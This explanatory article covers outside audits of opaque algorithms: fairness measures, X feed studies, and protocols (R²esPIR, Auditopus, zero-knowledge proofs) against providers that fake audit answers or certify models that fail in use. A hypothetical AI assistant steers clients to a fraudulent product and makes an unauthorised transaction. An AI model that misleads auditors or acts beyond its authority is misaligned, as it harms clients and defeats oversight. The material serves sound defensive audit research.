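# Auditing opaque algorithms from outside: reverse engineering of machine-learning systems and blockchains

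## What makes an algorithm opaque, and what an outsider can see of it

An algorithm is a series of steps for solving a problem or reaching a defined outcome. Banks use algorithms to decide who gets a loan, tax offices use them to choose whom to inspect, and social networks use them to pick what each user reads. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that secrecy, complexity or both hide how they make decisions. Outside investigators, such as journalists, academics or regulators, examine a system without working for the organisation that runs it. Some reverse engineer the system, which means working out how it functions from its behaviour or finished form, without the designer's account. Others audit it, which means testing it systematically against a stated question or standard, such as whether a lender's model refuses women more often than men with the same finances.

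### Secrecy, skill and scale

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity that people often confuse: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical skill, and the scale of learned models.

Secrecy is the simplest cause of opacity. Companies withhold their methods to prevent competitors from copying them, to prevent people from cheating them, or to avoid scrutiny. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a firm can keep even a decision tree secret, although it is only a series of questions that anybody could follow on paper. Public bodies also hide their models; de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, lists tax, police and airport security departments among those that do. Competition has made AI developers more guarded about their data and designs, according to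 *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), although the developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek publish part of theirs.

Lack of skill is a different obstacle. Most people cannot read code, so they learn nothing when a company publishes its source code.

The scale of learned models would make them hard to understand even if every company published everything and everyone could program. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software themselves, but in machine learning they write a procedure that finds rules in data. The result is a large set of numbers that nobody chose individually. Neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, are one example.

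A neural network passes numbers through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and (under one common rule) passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit in a lender's network receives an applicant's income, 3, and debts, 2, both in tens of thousands. It multiplies income by a weight of 0.5 and debts by a weight of −1, then adds a constant of 1, so it computes 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. The result is an activation, an intermediate number that exists only while the network processes this applicant. The weights stay the same for every applicant. They come from training, in which a program runs the network on many examples, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it.

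The last layer produces logits, which are raw scores for each possible output. A standard formula converts them into probabilities by dividing e^(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the logit of output i, by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all outputs. A language model computes one logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If there were only three candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then picks one candidate and shows the user only the word, without the logits or probabilities.

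This arithmetic is hard to understand only because there is so much of it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran one of their audits on a version of Llama with about 70 billion weights. An expert who has such a model can read every weight and recompute an answer step by step without knowing what any particular weight is for.

Most outsiders never see the weights of a commercial model. The company usually keeps them on its own servers and offers an API, an interface through which outside programs send requests and get answers.

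### A ledger that anyone can read

A public blockchain is a shared ledger of transactions that, unlike a company's model, is open to outsiders. Many computers keep copies of it. Past entries are very hard to change because each block of entries contains a digest of the block before it, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to redo every later block and get the other computers to accept the result.

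An account on the ledger appears as an address, a string of characters with no name attached. A transaction is a signed instruction, for example to move half a bitcoin from one address to another. The holder of a secret key signs it, and anyone can check the signature. On Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, anyone can also look up the addresses, the amount and the approximate time. Ethereum, another large blockchain, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that run when someone sends them a transaction. The ledger stores these programs as bytecode, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from the programmer's text. Compiling removes the programmer's comments and most of the helpful names.

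Anyone can read a public blockchain's whole ledger without permission and still not know who paid whom or what a given program is meant to do. Of Burrell's three sources of opacity, secrecy mostly doesn't apply here, but lack of technical skill and the scale of the system matter as much as ever. Investigators of a company's model are short of evidence, while those studying a public ledger have plenty and must connect addresses to people and work out what programs are for.

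### Why disclosure disappoints, and what reverse engineering offers instead

Accountability requires establishing what a system did and who must answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable duty to explain and justify itself to the forum, which may question and judge it. The forum can be a court or the people the actor harmed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that accountability in practice also requires possible consequences for the actor and records that let someone trace what happened.

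Diakopoulos (2014), in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, a study written for journalists, gave three reasons not to expect too much from making organisations disclose how their systems work: trade secrets, manipulation, and the mental effort of following a complex process. The full text, Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), explains that firms hold back whatever would hurt their business. The US Freedom of Information Act also exempts trade secrets, so an agency can refuse requests about software that it bought from a contractor. On manipulation, the text cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Disclosure has worked for restaurant inspection scores and much less well for nutrition labels, but an inspection score is much easier to use than a description of a ranking algorithm.

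Manipulation is a greater worry for some algorithms than for others. De Laat compares hotel rankings with predictive models. A hotel owner who learns that guests' ratings of cleanliness count will clean the rooms, which is the desired result. A predictive model relies on indicators. It may use people's credit card history to predict whether they will repay a loan, for example, and they may be able to change how they use their cards without becoming any more likely to repay. Because of this problem, the risks to privacy and competition, and the difficulty of interpreting complex models, de Laat recommends full disclosure only to oversight bodies, at least for now.

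Diakopoulos proposed that journalists investigate opaque algorithms by reverse engineering them. Even a closed system has inputs and outputs, which Diakopoulos calls the black box's "two little openings". The investigator varies the inputs, records the outputs, and forms a theory of what connects them. In 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* used this method on online shops, simulating visits from different places and with different browsing histories. It found that prices at Staples, an office supplies chain, varied with the visitor's distance from a rival's store, which explained about 90 per cent of the pricing pattern.

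An algorithm is harder to audit when outsiders cannot access its inputs. News organisations obtained New York City's scores for its teachers and could see that something was wrong, since a teacher's scores for different classes or pupils correlated at only 24 per cent, but they could not tell why because the scoring criteria were not disclosed. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had a related difficulty in 2012 when it collected thousands of emails from Barack Obama's presidential campaign, along with survey answers from the recipients. It concluded in one case that the campaign was choosing its wording by age. After the election, its reporters learned that the campaign had used donation history, which happened to correlate with age. ProPublica had found a real pattern but misidentified the mechanism, and more emails of the same kind might not have corrected the mistake. Diakopoulos prefers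 experiments where they are possible, because setting the inputs gives the investigator better protection against this error.

Systems that change from day to day or adapt to each user are hard to study even with experiments. Christina Elmer, a professor of data journalism interviewed in AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, recalls that journalists soon had to drop their early attempts at reverse engineering. She gives TikTok's personalised recommendations as an example of what makes discrimination hard to measure or even prove. Diakopoulos also warned that software licences typically forbid reverse engineering.

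### Kroll's objection: inscrutability is no excuse

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks that treating the system as a closed box, as all of the above does, concedes too much. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that calling a system inscrutable focuses on the machinery and overlooks the people who built it and chose to use it. Somebody decided that the system was good enough for its job, and others can examine the reasons for that decision even if nobody can follow the system's calculations.

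Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. The first is to examine its design, including its purpose, its requirements, the alternatives the designers rejected, and how they tested the result. The second is to examine its inputs, outputs and effects in the world, as outside audits do. Source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for either. Kroll calls it malpractice when an organisation can neither explain a system's design nor provide measurements of its performance. He does not accept complexity as a defence, because aircraft are complex too and their makers still give strong guarantees of safety.

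Kroll's best example combines the two approaches. ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores arrested people on their risk of re-arrest, and found that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The disparity is a mathematical consequence of the difference in arrest rates between the groups and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. The audit of outputs exposed the harm, but only the design requirement, a decision that someone made and can be asked to defend, explains where it came from.

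This argument is convincing about responsibility but less useful to an outside investigator, because it shows that somebody could explain the system, not that an outsider can make them do it. Kroll admits that design information generally does not reach the people who need it for review, and that good audit data achieve nothing if the authorities fail to act. The argument also fits a credit score, which can be tested against a single purpose, better than a general chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. Kroll regards a system whose results nobody can reproduce as badly engineered. That may be fair, but outsiders still have to audit such systems. Modern AI services often choose their words partly at random, and their operators can update the model without telling anyone.

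### Levels of access

What an investigator can establish depends heavily on what the organisation lets them see, or fails to keep from them. For a lender's model the levels look like this:

| Level | What the investigator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers to inputs, and nothing else (black-box access) | "Refused" |
| Scores | The logits or probabilities behind an answer | A 62 per cent chance of default |
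| Internals | Weights and activations (white-box access) | The 0.5 that one unit computed for one applicant |
| Code | The text of the programs that train or surround the model | A rule that refuses anyone above 60 per cent |
| Records | Logs, training data, design documents, internal test results | The past loans from which the model learned |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes code and most kinds of records as outside-the-box access, and uses "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for an investigator who has the logs and the instructions given to the system but cannot see the model's internals. The levels of access also don't form a strict order. In the Dutch city of Rotterdam, reporters from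 Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained a welfare-fraud model together with its training data and user manuals, while other investigators have weights without data, or logs without weights.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a hypothetical case to show how this affects accountability. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare logs, instructions and stored documents, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause with much less confidence. The provider would have to account for poisoned training data, while the firm would probably have to account for weak checks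 on transactions. The regulator may have to decide between them despite having the least evidence.

What an outsider can see also depends on time and background information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat both as separate from access to the model, and note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. How much each further level of access adds depends on what the investigator is looking for.

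### Five designs for an audit

Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of systems in public use and sorted them by method, with definitions from earlier work by Christian Sandvig and colleagues:

- *Code audit*: the researchers get hold of the algorithm's code and analyse it.
- *Direct scrape*: they query the system itself, through an API or in some other systematic way. Diakopoulos did this with 110 sex-related words to find out which ones Google and Bing would not complete.
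- *Sock puppet*: they write programs that pose as users and record what the system shows them.
- *Carrier puppet*: they also use invented users, but these act on the live system, so that real people may feel the effects.
- *Crowdsourcing*: they hire real users to test the system.

Code audits were rare, and Bandy called for more of them at a time when a growing number of influential algorithms had open code. The other four designs rely on a system's outputs, which leaves them open to cheating. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test in advance can change the answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

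## Auditing a decision system by questions, when the company may answer falsely

Suppose a lender uses a classifier, a program that reads a loan application and answers yes or no. An auditor with black-box access wants to know whether the lender approves people in one group, say men, more often than people in another. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two approval rates:

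gap = P(yes | group 1) − P(yes | group 0)

P(yes | group 1) is the probability that the classifier approves an applicant picked at random from group 1. The auditor sets a tolerance beforehand, for example 0.05, and the lender fails if the gap between the two groups' probabilities exceeds it, whichever group is favored. The measure suits outside auditors because it depends only on the classifier's answers, so they don't need to know which applicants would have repaid their loans.

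### How many questions it takes

The auditor cannot send every possible application and has to estimate the gap from a sample. The standard error measures how much such an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next. With n₁ and n₀ independently drawn applications from the two groups, and approval rates p₁ and p₀, it is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )

In about 95 audits out of 100, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap.

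Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications per group, and the lender approves 60 per cent in one and 50 per cent in the other. The standard error is √(0.24/400 + 0.25/400) = 0.035, so the gap is 0.10 plus or minus about 0.07. It could be as small as 0.03, within the tolerance, or as large as 0.17. Narrowing the margin to 0.02 takes about 4,700 applications per group, nearly 12 times as many, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

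The formula also assumes that the sample resembles the people who really apply. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, explain why such samples are hard to get. Data-protection law covers realistic inputs such as job applications and patient records, public test sets may not match the population, and commercial APIs charge for every query. (Researchers have also measured how much a view of the model's internals would add, but the auditor here has none.)

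### COMPAS and the choice of a measure

The parity gap is only one measure of fairness, and the best-known dispute in the field was about which measure to use. ProPublica's 2016 case against COMPAS rested on how often black and white people were wrongly rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the proper test was whether people with the same rating were re-arrested at the same rate, whatever their race. The program did well by that test, because the rates for black and white people with the same rating were roughly equal.

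Both sides' figures were correct. Later that year Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that a program usually cannot satisfy both requirements when the groups are re-arrested at different rates. The main exception is a program that predicts perfectly.

For example, suppose the police will re-arrest 500 of the 1,000 people in one group and 300 of the 1,000 in another. A program flags 60 per cent of the future re-arrests in each group, and 60 per cent of its flags in each group are correct. In the first group it flags 500 people, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. In the second it flags 300, 180 correctly and 120 wrongly. It therefore wrongly flags 40 per cent of the 500 people in the first group who will not be re-arrested, and 17 per cent of the 700 such people in the second. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups,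 but a person who will not be re-arrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

An auditor therefore has to choose the measure before starting and defend that choice. Measures that compare errors also require facts that can't be learned from the answers alone, such as which borrowers later repaid their loans.

### Answers meant only for the auditor

The arithmetic so far depends on the lender answering honestly. But companies usually know when an official audit is under way, and one that recognises the auditor's queries can treat them differently from ordinary traffic. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches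 and deleted the scams it found. This made the problem look smaller than it was.

It takes very few false answers to change a verdict. In a group of 400 queries, one changed answer moves the approval rate by 1/400, or 0.0025. A lender with a true gap of 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.05 needs to falsify only 20 of its 800 answers. In general the minimum is

(|gap| − tolerance) × n_min

rounded up, where n_min is the number of queries in the smaller group. An audit with few queries from a minority is therefore especially easy to cheat.

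The auditor can fight back with queries whose true answers are already known, perhaps because someone sent them to the lender earlier as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues call these queries canaries. If the model has not changed in the meantime, a single mismatch exposes the lender. Let m be the number of false answers among n, k the number of canaries, and q the probability that the lender fails to recognise a given canary. The chance of catching the lender is then

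1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

With 20 false answers among 800, ten canaries and q = 0.8, that comes to 18 per cent. More canaries would help, but the auditor has to obtain a trustworthy answer for each.

### Hiding the audit in a larger set

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026, called R²esPIR, keeps the lender from knowing which answers the auditor will look at. It has four steps:

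1. The lender and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate applications, which either of them may propose.
2. The lender runs its classifier on all of them, stores the answers, and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the stored answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the candidates and fetches the lender's answers to those, without revealing which ones.
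4. The auditor computes the gap on the sample and passes or fails the lender.

The third step relies on private information retrieval, a method for reading one entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. Suppose the stored answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts each number in the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends the results to the lender. The lender multiplies each encrypted number by its own answer in the same position and adds up the products, which the encryption allows without the key. The sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, but only the auditor can decrypt it, and the lender cannot distinguish this request from a request for any other answer.

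The lender sees the whole candidate set and the number of requests. The auditor learns no more than in an ordinary audit, because the other answers stay hidden. This may matter to a lender that regards its model as a trade secret.

A lender that wants to cheat must now falsify answers across the whole candidate set and hope that the random sample comes out well. Godinot and colleagues prove that it passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it falsifies

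(|gap| − tolerance + γ) × N_min answers, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

N_min is the number of candidates in the smaller group, and n_min is how many of them are in the audit sample. The term γ is a safety margin against an unlucky draw.

In the lender's case, suppose the candidate set holds 4,000 applications from each group and the auditor again fetches 400 from each. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, γ is about 0.15. That is three times the tolerance, so the theorem does not guarantee the lender that chance even if the lender erases its gap. Erasing the gap takes 400 false answers out of 8,000, or 5 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent in the ordinary audit. With the same ten canaries, the auditor would then catch the lender 34 per cent of the time instead of 18.

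This improvement is smaller than one might expect from the jump from 20 false answers to 400. The chance that canaries catch a lender depends on the share of its answers that are false, and that share rises only because a cautious lender adds a margin. The theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass reliably, but a lender content with an even chance of passing needs fewer. It could reduce its gap on the candidate set to exactly 0.05 by falsifying 2.5 per cent of its answers, and the canaries would catch it no more often than before. Honest lenders can also fail when samples are small. With 400 queries per group, a lender with no gap would fail roughly one audit in seven by chance.

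The experiments follow the same pattern. Godinot and colleagues trained their own classifiers on three public datasets and simulated a provider that wants to hide half of its gap. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit sample. Three of their seven settings are shown here:

| Data and groups compared | True gap | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit | Caught with 50 canaries, ordinary and hidden |
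|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% and 36% |
| COMPAS records, by race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% and 90% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% and 2.8% |

In all seven settings γ exceeds the tolerance, so the hidden-audit figures describe a provider that erases its whole gap instead of half of it, which is why the detection rate doubles. The result for hate speech is poor because the gap is tiny and the minority makes up only 8 per cent of the candidates.

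The retrieval itself takes little time and traffic. Fetching one answer from a 128 KiB database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. With an 8 GiB database, it took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the preparation, in which the lender has to run its model on every candidate.

The larger obstacle is getting the lender to take part. A regulator may have the power to compel it, but a newsroom or university usually does not. The candidate set must also resemble the lender's real applicants, since a lender can treat the candidates fairly and everyone else unfairly.

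### Auditors who work for the company

Outsiders who cannot compel a company can instead protect themselves by not announcing the audit. In their October 2026 work, Biswas and colleagues assume that a platform cannot tell auditors' queries from those of ordinary users, and so answers the auditors honestly. Because one organisation rarely has enough realistic queries, they imagine hospitals, employers and civil-society groups auditing a model together, and they worry that some of these groups may secretly side with the platform.

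The auditors do not have to share sensitive records. Each one reports four counts: how many queries it sent from each group, and how many of these received a yes. Adding up everyone's counts before computing the rates gives the same gap that one auditor with all the data would find. Averaging the auditors' separate estimates does not, because their samples can differ widely. In one test with 20 auditors, the spread of the middle 90 per cent of the separate estimates grew from 0.14 to 1.81 as the researchers made the samples less alike. Many auditors then found a disparity in the wrong direction.

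When auditors add up their counts, nobody can check a count without seeing the queries behind it. Biswas and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a language model that sorted online comments into toxic and harmless. It labelled 21 per cent of the comments mentioning Christians toxic and 44 per cent of those mentioning Muslims, a gap of −0.23. When 20 honest auditors and two dishonest ones exchanged their counts once, the invented counts moved the joint estimate to within 0.05 of zero, the range that passed as fair.

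Their defence, Auditopus, splits the audit into rounds, with 300 queries per auditor in each. This limits what any single report can contribute and builds up a history for every auditor. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same pile of queries, so its counts vary only by chance from round to round. A dishonest one has to keep adjusting its counts to cancel those of the others. Each auditor therefore computes S, the number of standard deviations between a colleague's new report and that colleague's earlier ones, up to a maximum of 8, and gives the new report a weight of 1/(1 + S)². A report one standard deviation off gets a quarter of full weight, and one eight or more off gets 1/81.

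Comparing auditors with their own past is better than comparing them with each other, because an honest auditor with unusual clients will differ from the majority. Tests on a model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies used 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. Without a defence, an unfair model passed as fair in 97 per cent of runs. Taking the median of the auditors' approval rates, a standard precaution, reduced this to 24 per cent, and Auditopus reduced it to 3 per cent. Most of the remaining failures involved a model with a gap of 0.06, where a very small distortion changes the verdict.

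Biswas and colleagues also assume that dishonest auditors do not coordinate. They acknowledge that an attacker whose false reports stay consistent can evade detection based on past reports, but can then no longer adjust them to what the honest auditors report. Neither Auditopus nor R²esPIR covers a company that answers falsely and also has an ally among the auditors.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

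An auditor could ask the company to prove that it used the model it claims to use, instead of inferring honesty from its answers. Kroll, Huey and colleagues brought this idea into the legal debate in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016). They observed that publishing a rule does not show whether an official followed it in a particular case. A traveller picked out by airport security, for example, may still wonder whether staff applied the rule or chose them on a whim. They called for procedural regularity, meaning that decisions follow rules announced in advance and applied consistently. Their worked example was the US State Department's diversity visa lottery, and their tools included cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

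A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The lender feeds its model's weights and a secret random number into a public function and hands over the short result. The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the model from it, and binding, so that the lender cannot later open it to reveal a different model (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*).

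A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, including the evidence for it. An honest prover can always convince the checker, and a prover who lacks the evidence almost never can. The lender could use such a proof to show the auditor that the committed model's parity gap on an agreed set of applications is below 0.05. Later it could attach a proof to each answer it gives a customer, showing that the same committed model produced the answer. A lender that showed the auditor one model and used another on the public would be unable to give valid proofs to customers who asked for them.

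Checking such a proof can take far less computation than repeating the calculation. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying tables of numbers, and multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 entries in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. To check a claim that A × B = C, the checker can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. This takes three million multiplications, and a wrong C almost never passes. Modern proof systems use more elaborate versions of this test and combine them with commitments so that the checker never needs the tables.

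Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it, although proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved all the calculations of a model with 32 billion weights on 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and cost about 6 cents. The proof is large, at 135 MiB, and takes 19 seconds to check. It is also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

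Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights. The company says it is concerned that users cannot tell whether the advertised model answered them or whether, for example, a routing service quietly substituted another one to save money. Solberg reports that FlashProve has proved answers from a model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of them used for each token, at about 111 tokens a second on one processor, with proofs of about 19 MB. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. By default, a proof checks only one token of the reply, and it does not check the random choice of words that most chatbots make.

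Both systems' proofs apply to a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with things such as the order of additions, while the proofs need exact whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight model picked the same most likely next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. FlashProve's version differed from its original on 7 to 9 per cent of tokens. A company could also use the whole-number version for its customers. If it does not, the two versions of a lender's model might disagree about applicants near the approval threshold.

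Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, avoids this by proving randomly chosen pieces of the calculation as the company really ran it, within rounding error. This gives a weaker guarantee, because with the default settings a company can get just under half of the calculation wrong every time and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, would make nearly all of the calculation wrong and so be detected.

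Researchers have also begun to prove how a company trained a model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proofs on a test text of 512 tokens took 16 to 131 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion weights, plus about two minutes per billion weights for the commitment. Many lenders' classifiers are far smaller than these language models, so proof time may not be what stops lenders from providing proofs.

### Certified models that fail in use

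A sound proof can still certify a bad model. Luck and colleagues showed this without breaking any cryptography, by building models that scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. The proofs were correct about the audit data, but the company had seen those data before committing to a model and had trained it to do well on them and badly elsewhere. Similar attacks worked on certificates of fairness and privacy, and common statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal them. Six of the nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

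Their remedy is for the company to commit first, and only then for the auditor to draw test data that are independent of the model and its training. R²esPIR lacks this protection because the lender sees all the candidates before it answers.

A public ledger can document this order for outsiders. If the company puts the digest of its commitment into a blockchain transaction, anyone can see roughly when it did so, and neither the company nor the auditor can change the entry or its date unnoticed. When the auditor then publishes the test data, the public no longer has to take the auditor's word that the commitment came first. A proof can take up 135 MiB, but it can be stored elsewhere, because a digest on the ledger is enough to expose any later change to it.

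The ledger shows only that a certain digest existed by a certain date, not that the model behind it is good or that the company told the truth about where its data came from. A company might also register several models and later point to the most convenient one, so the audit's rules would have to specify which entry counts before testing begins.

No proof or ledger can show whether the data or the measure was right. Lenders learn whether people repay only when they lend to them, so their records contain no evidence about the applicants they refused. COMPAS had a similar problem, because an arrest is not the same as a crime. On the measure, Kroll and colleagues cautioned that a consistently applied rule may still be bad policy. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay, and 600 of 1,000 in another, and the lender approves 600 people from each group, all of whom would repay.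 The lender's parity gap is zero, and it could prove this to any auditor and record the proof on a ledger. Yet it refuses a quarter of the applicants who would repay in the first group and none in the second.

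## X's recommendation feed, studied through accounts, an experiment and published code

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, offers each user two feeds of short posts. The "Following" feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The default "For You" feed also includes posts from other accounts. A recommender system chooses and orders the posts in this feed by predicting what each user will respond to.

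Researchers want to know whether X's recommendation feed favours one political side. The feed's content depends on who is looking and when, so auditors can't test it the way they might test a lender, by sending the same loan application twice and comparing the answers. Investigators have studied it using test accounts, an experiment on real users, and code that the company published.

### Accounts that imitate users

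Investigators can use sock puppets, programs that pose as users, to choose what kind of user views the feed. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues ran 20 such accounts around the US midterm elections of November 2022 for *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025). They picked ten Senate candidates, five from each main party, and had two accounts follow each candidate. Twice a day, one account in each pair followed six more users whom its existing contacts had retweeted, and the other followed six whom Twitter suggested. The accounts never posted, replied or liked anything. Twitter restricted two of them, which left 18 for the analysis.

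The researchers scored each account from −1 to 1 by the politics of the users it followed. Five accounts leaned left, five leaned right and eight were neutral. They compared each account's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. A feed's slant depended mostly on whom the account followed, but the algorithm shifted it slightly to the right for all three groups. The algorithm also showed less election content to the left-leaning accounts, and more posts about false or misleading election stories to the right-leaning and neutral ones.

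The test accounts only followed other accounts, so the comparison isolates what the recommender does with a list of followed accounts. Real users also click, like and linger on posts, and the recommender learns from this behaviour, so their feeds may be more or less skewed than those of the test accounts. Duskin and colleagues therefore call their result a baseline. They left out likes partly to avoid spreading misleading election posts. They also point out that most Twitter users rarely post, though people who never post may still like posts every day.

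Investigators can use a test account's activity to signal a preference, but they have to check that the platform's recommendations reflect it. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, first had accounts watch political videos passively, which had little effect on TikTok's recommendations. They then had 20 accounts search for five well-known partisan channels a day and watch ten videos from each, for three days. Afterwards, they collected about 60 recommended videos per account without playing them, to avoid influencing the recommendations further. An account passed if more than 35 per cent of these videos were political and more of those matched its assigned side than the opposing one. Seventeen accounts passed, four of them only after extra training. For the accounts trained to lean left, 45 per cent of the recommended videos were left-leaning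 and 5 per cent were right-leaning.

Such a check confirms that the platform treats an account as left- or right-leaning, but not that the account resembles a real person's, which may also reflect interests and relationships outside politics. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, describe a common criticism of test accounts: recommenders learn from users' behaviour, so a study that ignores this behaviour cannot show what the algorithm itself amplifies.

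One study used data from 806 real users in the United States, whose algorithmic and chronological feeds other researchers had recorded at the same moments in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones. That advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, its type of verification badge, and whether the platform's owner, Elon Musk, replied to it or shared its posts. In a politically balanced subset of 376 people, Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. These are correlations, but they suggest that a feed can favor one political side even if its algorithm has no rule about politics.

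### An experiment on people who use X

None of this shows whether the feed changes what people think. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in the summer of 2023 without X's help. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they were using, and randomly assigned each person to the chronological or the algorithmic feed. They paid participants $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and completing a second survey, on average seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 were using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

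This amounts to two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. In each, the researchers compared people who had to change feeds with people who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Effect of switching on, in points (95% interval) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 77% | 82% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
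| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33% | 41% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8% | 12% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

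To find out why, the researchers had several hundred participants run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of both feeds. News organisations accounted for 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the algorithmic one. Political activists accounted for 22 per cent in the chronological feed and 27 per cent in the algorithmic one. The share of conservative posts was about 3 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed, and the share of liberal posts was about 1 point higher.

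People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began to follow more conservative activists. This may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since people keep following the accounts they found through it and still see those accounts' posts. Gauthier and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the survey did not capture. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, also found no effect on political attitudes.

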